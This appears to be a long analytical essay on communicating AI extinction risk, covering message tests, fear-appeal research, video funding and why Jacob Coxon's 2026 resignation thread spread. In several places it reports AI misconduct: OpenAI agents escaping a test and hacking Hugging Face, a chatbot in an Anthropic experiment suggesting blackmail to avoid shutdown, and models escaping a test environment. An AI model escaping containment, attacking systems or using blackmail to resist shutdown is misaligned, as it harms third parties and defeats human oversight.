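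Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for critics who say extinction warnings distract from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said existing national and international processes were best placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. That division may have been sensible, since a summit suits problems that cross borders, but it would look like distraction if the other processes then did little.

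None of these cases shows what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem with the claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused the investment boom directly, and the warnings may have followed from it. The paper also questions whether more hype would necessarily leave less effort for present harms. It takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives could create a distraction by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

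Some people who fear extinction think that disputes over present harms hurt their cause. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that fights over AI ethics have made "safety" a toxic word to the US administration and many in Congress, who are willing to discuss existential risk once someone gets a chance to explain it. This is one observer's impression of Washington. If it is right, the two causes can damage each other's political reputations even if voters stay just as concerned about both.

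### Whether concern carries over from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't settle whether concern about present harms makes people more concerned about extinction. Their article doesn't estimate how headlines about present harms changed fear of existential risk, and a commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out that the effect need not be the same in both directions.

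The reader argued that halting AI development because it might kill everyone would also prevent many smaller harms. People who object only to a biased hiring program, the reader added, may be content with an unbiased one, and may draw money and talent towards fixing the bias. The reader thought campaigners should tell these people that their concern matters too, and that a halt would go a long way towards addressing it.

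In a podcast summary, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes the AI safety community as split over whether the growing backlash against AI could distract from the biggest risks. The backlash includes unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions and environmentalists fighting data centres. This concern reverses the original distraction argument, that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, and so far it has been tested much less.

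The optimistic view is also mostly untested. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* imagines a parent who first pays attention to AI companions, learns why companies can't make them reliably safe for children, and then sees what this means for other uses of AI. The essay calls this a wager. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* needs only a weaker form of carry-over, because it proposes moving from scandals to general rules, which doesn't require the public to fear extinction.

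Surveys show that worries about AI go together. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers depend on which others. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, concerns about different subjects were closely connected. Among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on what they thought of the policies themselves. This pattern would appear if worry about one harm led people to worry about others, but also if a general distrust of technology companies made the same people worry about everything.

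### A script that began with present harms

Engagious tried to make concern about familiar AI problems carry over to catastrophic risks. It ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. The firm expected a script to gain credibility by starting with problems people already recognised, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The script could then introduce catastrophic risks and finish with the case for regulation.

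In July, starting with familiar harms was not enough to make catastrophe believable to conservatives. The script's reason for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The result is also bad for campaigns that rely on famous names. The argument from expert opinion also did worst in the AI Impacts poll, though perhaps for a different reason. Conservatives in the dial tests may have distrusted executives who keep building what they warn about. Engagious does not report their reasons, and it did not test warnings from scientists who do not run companies.

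Between the two rounds, more details emerged about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

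A concrete event may well persuade people better than a billionaire's opinion, but the dial tests can't establish that because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it was true of themselves, and used the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The tests had no control group, and the firm published neither scores nor the number of participants. People in focus groups hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

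The firm also doesn't say who paid for the research. On the page for Engagious' *Swing Voter Project*, it describes its business as testing and refining messages for companies and issue campaigns. It wrote the pro-safety script, revised it after the first round and then judged the revision a success. The firm says the opposing script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments", including miraculous promises about health and food that participants did not believe. A stronger opposing script would probably have included arguments about China.

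Another experiment also suggests that concrete stories help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable individual victims increased it more than statistical ones. Participants also rated the individual stories as more vivid, and this difference in vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The victim in the Hugging Face story is a company, so the story might have worked even better if it had included an engineer who noticed the attack and tried to stop it.

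### Science fiction and what became plausible

Mentioning science fiction did not seem to make people dismiss the August script, though campaigners often worry that science fiction films make AI risk sound invented. Participants had just heard about a real event, and they made sense of it by comparing it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script's own reference to Hollywood may have given them a familiar point of comparison.

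Some of those films are better guides than others. The computer in *2001*, like Skynet in *Terminator 2*, turns on people who mean to disconnect it. In *Maximum Overdrive*, lorries and kitchen appliances come to life and attack people. A participant who went home thinking of *Maximum Overdrive* may have been just as alarmed as one who went home thinking of *2001* or *Terminator 2*, and the dial scores would not show which kind of film each had in mind.

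Engagious also does not say which danger the Hugging Face story made most believable to the August groups. The script's "future problems" included people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. The incident showed that AI agents could escape a test and attack a real company, but human extinction would take several more steps. Cal Newport accepted that Hugging Face was damaged and still expected mayhem rather than catastrophe. The groups may have ended up with a similar view.

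Researchers would need at least four scripts, randomly assigned, to separate the effect of the order from that of the Hugging Face incident. Two would start with present harms and two with catastrophe, and one of each pair would include the incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people find loss of control plausible when the script starts with catastrophe and leaves out the incident. If starting with present harms raised this to 33%, and adding the incident raised it to 50% whichever topic came first, campaigners would do better to look for good examples than to debate the order. If the incident helped only after a discussion of jobs and children, Engagious would have been right about the order as well.

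### Policies people support anyway

Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Under these policies, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would report worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" could turn AI off in a crisis. Export controls on AI chips would also tighten, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

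This is encouraging for campaigners who begin with present harms. People who doubt that an AI system will ever escape control were willing to support testing, incident reports and a kill switch, all of which would be useful if one did. Conservatives were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round, including a woman who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

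However, most American adults already support measures like these. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July poll in which 89% of American adults supported making companies publish safety-test results and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. With support already at 89%, even a perfect message can add only 11 points. Agreement with the six policies therefore can't show that the script worked, or that one kind of warning works better than another.

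MIRI and ControlAI could also reply that they are asking for something much harder. None of the six policies would stop a company from building superintelligence or make voters give up a product they like. Engagious did not ask about a ban, and people who support a kill switch without fearing extinction may still need that fear before they would accept a ban.

Its participants came closest when they discussed China. Some conservative men objected that nothing would make China hold back if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, the kind of solution ControlAI wants, but Engagious doesn't say what they thought the agreement should forbid.

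## Does concern turn into action?

People in the Engagious focus groups supported a kill switch for AI, but agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy. Phoning a legislator takes time and going to a protest can be embarrassing, so a campaign can worry many people without getting any of them to do either. Researchers have studied the gap between fear and action since the 1950s, mostly by testing frightening messages about health.

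### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, still one of the most widely used explanations of how people respond to frightening messages. In her model, people first judge the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that this includes its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems small or remote, they lose interest.

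If a threat seems serious, people become afraid and consider the recommended action. What they do next depends on whether they believe the action works (response efficacy) and whether they believe they can take it (self-efficacy). People who hold both beliefs tend to take the action, which Witte called danger control. Those who doubt either one tend towards fear control, managing their fear without addressing the threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes this as resisting the message instead of adopting the behaviour that would avert the harm.

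| How the threat seems | How the action seems | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Small or remote | Hardly considered | Nothing |
| Serious | Effective and manageable | Danger control: the person acts |
| Serious | Useless or too difficult | Fear control: the person avoids, denies or resents the message |

A parent who hears that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself can get rid of it in a minute by deleting it from the family's devices. The same parent may hear that superintelligence could kill everyone and be asked to email a legislator. Sending the email is easy, but the parent may doubt that it would make a difference. Witte's model predicts that a parent who believes the warning but doubts the email would help will try to stop thinking about the warning.

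Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had described such reactions in 1953. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some people stopped paying attention, some turned on the communicator, and others forgot the message or played down the threat. Campaigners should be careful about diagnosing these reactions, because someone who calls an AI campaigner a "doomer" may be managing fear, or may have listened calmly and found the argument weak. The model can explain almost any response after the fact, so a fair test has to measure how people judge the threat and the action before observing how they respond.

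### What experiments with frightening messages found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, those who saw the frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation (d = 0.29). This means that a random person from that group would be closer to the recommendation than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

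| Type of message | Effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asking for a single action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asking for a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

Messages without efficacy information still worked, though less well, which counts against the stronger claim that fear without efficacy backfires. Messages can still backfire in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

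Making a message more than moderately frightening didn't seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.24). The estimate is imprecise, but it gives campaigners little reason to add gruesome details to a warning that already mentions human extinction.

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted statements about either kind of efficacy, so their figures can't show which kind matters. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages influenced intentions and behaviour more when they said the recommended action works. Telling people they were able to do it made no reliable difference. This evidence suggests that AI campaigners, who often stress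 how little time an email takes, would do better to explain what emails achieve.

There is much less evidence on behaviour alone. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. According to Bigsby and Albarracín's summary of those studies, very frightening messages worked better when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low (d = 0.31). *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw a version that wasn't frightening.

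### Why health advice may not transfer to AI

Most of the experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis concerned health, but the subject may not matter much. The average effect was 0.28 for health messages and 0.31 for the rest. It was 0.24 in the thirteen samples about the environment or society, though the confidence interval was wide (0.02 to 0.45).

A bigger difference is whether one person can remove the danger. A tetanus vaccine protects whoever gets it, even if nobody else is vaccinated. An email about superintelligence helps only if many other people write too, legislators act on the emails, and other countries cooperate. If 1,000 emails raised a bill's chance of passing by one percentage point (an invented figure), each email would add an average of 0.001 percentage points. Someone who fully accepts the extinction message could reasonably decide that their own email isn't worth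 sending, and telling them how easy it is to send wouldn't address their reason.

Campaigners could instead talk about what groups have achieved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research crediting nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945. Campaigners can truthfully give this evidence to someone who thinks campaigning never works, although a list of successes doesn't show how many groups failed.

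The extinction message also emphasises severity, which may be a mistake. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.63). Most people already know that extinction would be bad, but they may need to hear why it could happen in their lifetime. Explaining that requires the timelines and arguments that a short warning leaves out.

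Political campaigns also need people to act repeatedly, such as by attending meetings for two years, not just sending one email. The average effect for repeated actions was half as large as for single actions. The pooled experiments didn't randomly assign topics or types of action, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Participants were about 23 years old on average, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students, who may respond differently from the parents and retired people whom politicians hear from.

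### Do people shut out talk of death?

The claim that people push away the extinction message rests on terror management theory. The theory holds that people would find the knowledge that they will die unbearable if they didn't protect themselves by believing in a culture that will outlast them and feeling that they are valuable members of it. Straight after a reminder of death, they try to dismiss the thought or argue that the danger doesn't apply to them. Later, when they are no longer thinking about death, they defend their beliefs and self-esteem more strongly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then lead most of them to dismiss it.

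In a typical experiment on terror management theory, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. They all then read essays praising and criticising their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments on the theory in 2010 and reported a correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology.

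Large replications have been much less favourable. In Many Labs 4 (Klein et al., 2022), 17 laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment of this kind with 1,550 participants after exclusions. They couldn't reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, objected to how an earlier version of the analysis had treated laboratories with small samples, and said the effect appeared in some of those with larger samples. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) also failed to find the effect in two preregistered experiments.

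These replications tested whether thinking about death makes people more patriotic, not whether it makes them ignore warnings. The meta-analysis of frightening messages is a more direct test, because 89 of its 248 samples used messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked three predictions from terror management theory and judged that the evidence supported none of them.

Mentioning death may weaken a message at first. When researchers measured the response on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated these effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlapped slightly, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. The difference of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance alone would produce one at least that large about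 2% of the time. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, which may explain the gap. The messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction on average, which suggests that people didn't simply shut them out.

Responses to health warnings may still be a poor guide to how people respond to warnings of extinction. Someone dying of cancer can take comfort in children, a country or work that will outlive them. Extinction would remove all of these, so terror management theory might predict that people defend themselves more strongly against warnings of it than against any health warning. But people's estimates of the risk rose after they read or heard about extinction, as described in an earlier section, which suggests that many don't respond with outright denial.

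In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, says that when he tells strangers in bars, airports and Ubers that he thinks we might all die, they usually swear and ask to hear more. This evidence is informal, and people who don't want to hear more may be too polite to say so.

### A test of fear and hope

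In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a master's student at Oxford tested whether these ideas apply to AI. Three groups each read a different article on AI risk, and a control group read none. All three articles said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One discussed only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Afterwards participants reported how they had felt while reading and answered questions about risk and policy.

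The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the existential risk the highest score, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest score. But people found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of fear.

By contrast, support for a federal agency to regulate AI was higher in all three groups than in the control group. It was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. Those readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to explain at least part of the article's effect. This fits the findings on response efficacy, except that these people were judging whether a law would work, not whether their own efforts would help to pass one.

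The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People supported the pause more if they felt more fear and less if they felt more hope. This makes sense, because someone who thinks researchers are already solving the problem has less reason to stop them. Campaigns for a new regulator and for a pause may therefore need different messages.

The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or discuss them in the next six months, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone did. It also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have affected the results. The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The findings on emotions are correlations, because participants were randomly assigned an article but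 not their emotional response to it.

### Worry and priority

People who want AI regulated may still care more about other issues. Only 31% of people in Seismic's June 2025 survey felt confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet respondents ranked AI low among important problems. Extinction ranked last among the AI concerns Seismic asked about, behind jobs and relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

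Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician has 100,000 constituents. 60,000 say AI worries them, but only 500 would change their vote over it, while 8,000 would change their vote over rent. The politician can agree with the 60,000 in every interview and spend the year on housing without losing many votes. A warning would change that calculation if it raised the 500 to 5,000, but hardly at all if it only raised the 60,000 to 70,000.

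It is unclear how much this changed in 2026. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI had become more prominent, even though the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They may be right, since a survey that records only each person's most important problem misses people who have moved AI from tenth place to third.

Searches are another rough measure of action. They take little effort, but people make them without a researcher asking. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 22-word statement, the 2023 open letter asking for a pause and the British safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide. The story of one boy's death seems to have led more people to look up AI policy than the most famous warnings about extinction had.

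### What people have done

Signing a petition is the easiest political action to count. Participants in the British trial of warnings signed one that the researchers gave them. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and its 2025 statement against building superintelligence attracted more than 100,000. These people had to find the page themselves, so their signatures are better evidence of motivation, though signing still took only a minute or so.

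Emailing a legislator takes a little more effort. In 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video made solely to get viewers to write to their representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. Viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views.

A separate collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but reportedly led to far fewer emails. If it produced under 2,000, fewer than one email was sent for every 700 views. These figures come from a video maker who had spoken to people involved. Nobody randomly assigned viewers to the two videos, so Siliconversations may have had more committed fans. But the gap is so large that the directness of the request probably explains some of it.

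That video's title, criticised in an earlier section, may still be a poor introduction to the subject. A campaign may have to choose between a title that gets emails and one that leaves viewers with an accurate idea of the risk. It could also attract viewers with the title and correct the title's message in the video.

Membership is harder to connect with a particular warning. PauseAI gained members after an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who expects advanced AI to be uncontrollable. This suggests that blunt talk about extinction recruits some people, but, as noted earlier, many of PauseAI's recruits care more about other complaints. Counting people at one of its protests wouldn't distinguish those who fear extinction from those who have lost work either.

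Effects on votes are even harder to measure, because each vote also reflects habit, party loyalty and views on dozens of issues. A campaign could get some evidence by showing its videos in randomly chosen districts and comparing turnout and results with the other districts. It would need many districts, because an effect large enough to matter in a close race could be smaller than the ordinary variation between them.

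### The attack at Sam Altman's home

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that people in the industry, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". It also reports that posts about Soares and Yudkowsky's book had appeared on a Substack account under the suspect's name.

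That links the name to the book, but it doesn't show that the book or any other warning caused the attack. Someone who reads about extinction may already be angry or disturbed for other reasons, and may look for writing that matches how they feel. Lehane also has a stake in that explanation, since his company is a target of the warnings.

The experiments on fear can't settle the question either. They measure average changes among ordinary participants, and we can learn almost nothing from an average about the one reader in several million who might turn violent. Campaigners can, without contradiction, believe that their message is safe for nearly everyone and still take care to condemn violence when they give it.

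### What a dollar of video buys

Campaigns pay to reach people who would never look for a warning about AI. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out which YouTube channels give donors the most for their money. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does. Their formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

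The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Qa is audience quality. An average person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more. Qf is fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys an important message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has long explained AI safety on YouTube. If a donor would give up two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.

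Qm measures how closely a video's message matches what the donor wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles had spent about $100,000 a year on his channel for ten years, or $1 million. They assumed that viewers watched a third of each video on average, which gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 31.6 per dollar. They estimated that promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, so the channel does well even before any adjustment for quality.

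They gave Miles's audience a score of 12, and his fidelity score is 1 by definition. If a donor set the alignment score at 0.5, purely for illustration, the result would be:

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 190 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

That falls within the range of 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen report for good channels. But the result depends heavily on opinion. They scored Rational Animations's audience at 4, and the same score would lower Miles's result to about 63. His score was high partly because people Abramovitch asked kept naming him first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. A career change is valuable, but people already in the field can't say much about how the channel affects everyone else.

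The data were also rough. A creator on the list complained that the estimate of his short videos' viewing time was ten times too low, and that the videos had cost $8,000, not $24,000. With his figures, his result rose from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, saying it included unpaid work, which creators can't provide forever. Abramovitch and Chen had also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but the creator counted closer to 1 million and said the rest belonged to other videos on the same channel.

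Even with better data, the formula would measure how long people watch, not whether they act. It also counts the hundredth minute someone spends on a subject the same as the first, though the hundredth probably changes them less. Abramovitch has replied that longer videos are more likely to lead people to do something, and that career changes, protests and letters to governments are what he really wants to buy. If so, a donor might replace viewing time with the number of actions per view. The Siliconversations video would then beat the Rational Animations one on emails, despite having about one-eighteenth of its views.

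That measure is biased toward actions a viewer can take at once. Someone might watch explanations of AI safety for three years before changing careers, and none of the videos would get credit for it. Donors could reduce this bias by judging each video on its purpose. They could count emails for a video that asks for emails, and use later surveys for one that tries to explain the subject. They would also need to know what the next dollar would achieve. Abramovitch and Chen calculated averages, and a channel that has already reached its natural audience may gain little from more money.

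### Programmes that recruit video creators

By 2026 several groups were paying creators who already had an audience. The Frame Fellowship ran an eight-week programme. Its dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books, and most were new to AI safety. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, including automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a similar scheme in 2025, and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

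At Miles's estimated rate of 31.6 minutes per dollar, $100,000 would buy about 3.2 million minutes of viewing, or ten minutes each for 316,000 people. New creators might do better or worse. Either way, the money could introduce many people to the subject each month, but it couldn't give most of a country the repeated exposure that people seem to need to remember something.

Creators can reach people whom AI researchers don't. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience were women and that her viewers came from the African diaspora, Britain, the United States and East Africa. She mostly talks about AI and work. Her viewers already trust her on that subject, so she could raise a more distant danger without first winning their attention.

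However, a sponsor can't expect a creator to share its beliefs. ControlAI paid for an episode of the science channel SciShow that had 1.8 million views. Its host, Hank Green, takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. His doubts may make him more credible to sceptical viewers, who might suspect a committed campaigner of exaggerating, but they may also leave those viewers less worried than ControlAI would like.

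Paying for videos also gives opponents an argument. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Leicht had warned that opposition to the AI industry would lose force if it looked manufactured, and sponsored videos make it easier to claim that it is. Hiding the sponsorship would give critics like Sacks a much stronger case, though disclosing it clearly wouldn't silence them.

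Creators also have to compete for clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. A viewer who read only the new title might think a chatbot had killed someone.

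A programme that pays for such videos could test whether the extra viewers act on them. It could give each video its own link to a tool for contacting legislators, then compare how many emails are completed under different titles. YouTube lets creators test titles on random groups of viewers, but the description link is usually the same whichever title a viewer sees, so the programme might have to release matched videos on similar channels instead. It could also ask a sample of viewers a month later what the experiment described in the video had found. If "murder" in the title brought in ten times as many viewers but no more emails, and half of those viewers remembered a killing that never happened, the extra viewers would not have been worth paying for.

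## Why similar warnings fared so differently from 2023 to 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left both companies over safety and warned the public when they left, but far fewer people saw their warnings.

### Checking the view counts

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, compares Coxon's announcement with two earlier ones. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

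Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research the article, so its numbers are worth checking. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (13 September 2026) gave Coxon's thread 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike's. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, put the count for Coxon's thread at more than 115 million. The three figures for Coxon's thread are consistent with a view count that was still rising.

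Fortune published its article less than 48 hours after Coxon's first post. Coxon therefore had at least 100 times as many views as Sharma over roughly the same length of time. The comparison with Leike is looser because his post had been online for more than two years.

One person can generate several views, so the count can't support Lichtenberg's reference to "over 100 million accounts". If paddo's figure adds up the views of all seven posts, someone who read the whole thread is counted seven times. But neither problem could explain a hundredfold gap.

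### What the posts had in common and what they didn't

| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Words that Lichtenberg quotes | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | "gambling with our lives" |
| Whom those words blame | One company | Nobody | Two companies |
| Opposition to data centres | Barely tracked | Turning into a majority | 71% or more opposed a local one |
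| Attack on Hugging Face | Two years away | Five months away | Two months earlier |
| Platform | X | X | X |

The quoted lines from Leike's and Coxon's posts are quite different, though Lichtenberg calls the posts "nearly identical". Leike's complaint about priorities could have come from an engineer leaving a car company. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", which answered a common objection in advance. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also described AI systems that could soon breach almost any security, and said that a temporary ban on improving them might be needed. He ended by addressing researchers at the companies, so he gave ordinary readers nothing to do except share the thread.

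Berger and Milkman's newspaper study suggests that a warning that makes people angry with someone should spread further than one that doesn't. The effect they found was far too small to multiply an audience by 100 in one step, but sharing compounds. Suppose each person who shared Coxon's post led to 1.6 times as many new sharers as each person who shared Sharma's. After ten rounds of sharing, the gap would be a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. A modest advantage in wording could therefore produce the whole difference, but so could a modest advantage in anything else, so we can infer very little about the cause from the size of the gap.

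Coxon's colleagues also backed him unusually fast. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported the account, including Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". By 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have helped the post spread. But colleagues are also more likely to comment on a post that is already spreading, so its reach may have prompted some of the support.

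Seniority can't explain the difference. Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, while Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent people, had given a similar warning when he left Google in 2023. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares can't be why people first shared his post, because he told Axios about it after the post had gone viral. In the same interview, he said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that his worry was where the industry was heading. Those comments were milder than his thread and probably reached far fewer people.

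All three researchers posted on X, so the platform doesn't explain the gap either. But X may have changed how it ranks posts between 2024 and 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that helped Coxon.

### A public that already disliked data centres

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Coxon had a readier audience. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not a political issue. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

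The timing of opposition to data centres fits Coxon and Hinton better than the cases between them. Leike's post drew about six times as many views as Sharma's did in two days, even though Leike posted when almost nobody was tracking the opposition and Sharma posted when it was near its turning point. The opposition also grew too early to explain a jump in September. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that a Quinnipiac University poll in mid-March, only weeks after Sharma's post, already found 65% of Americans against an AI data centre in their community.

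People's reasons for opposing data centres also have little to do with extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents mainly mentioned electricity costs, water use and noise. Talking Points Memo's column *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interprets the polls as showing "two distinct channels of opposition", fear of extinction and hostility to data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill might share Coxon's post because it embarrasses AI companies, without believing that AI will kill anyone. If so, hostility to data centres helped spread the post but may not have made more people believe it.

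### The summer's incidents and the July letter

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before Coxon resigned, and he called the attack a warning shot in his thread. In the Engagious dial tests, hearing about the attack seemed to make catastrophe more plausible to people who had not known of it. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that in the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident involving its own models. None of this had happened when Leike or Sharma resigned, so the incidents are a better candidate than data centres for what changed between February and September.

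Another warning from that summer had similar advantages but, by Lichtenberg's account, drew a much weaker political response. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter after OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. Most of the public already opposed local data centres, and the signatories were insiders with far more authority than Coxon.

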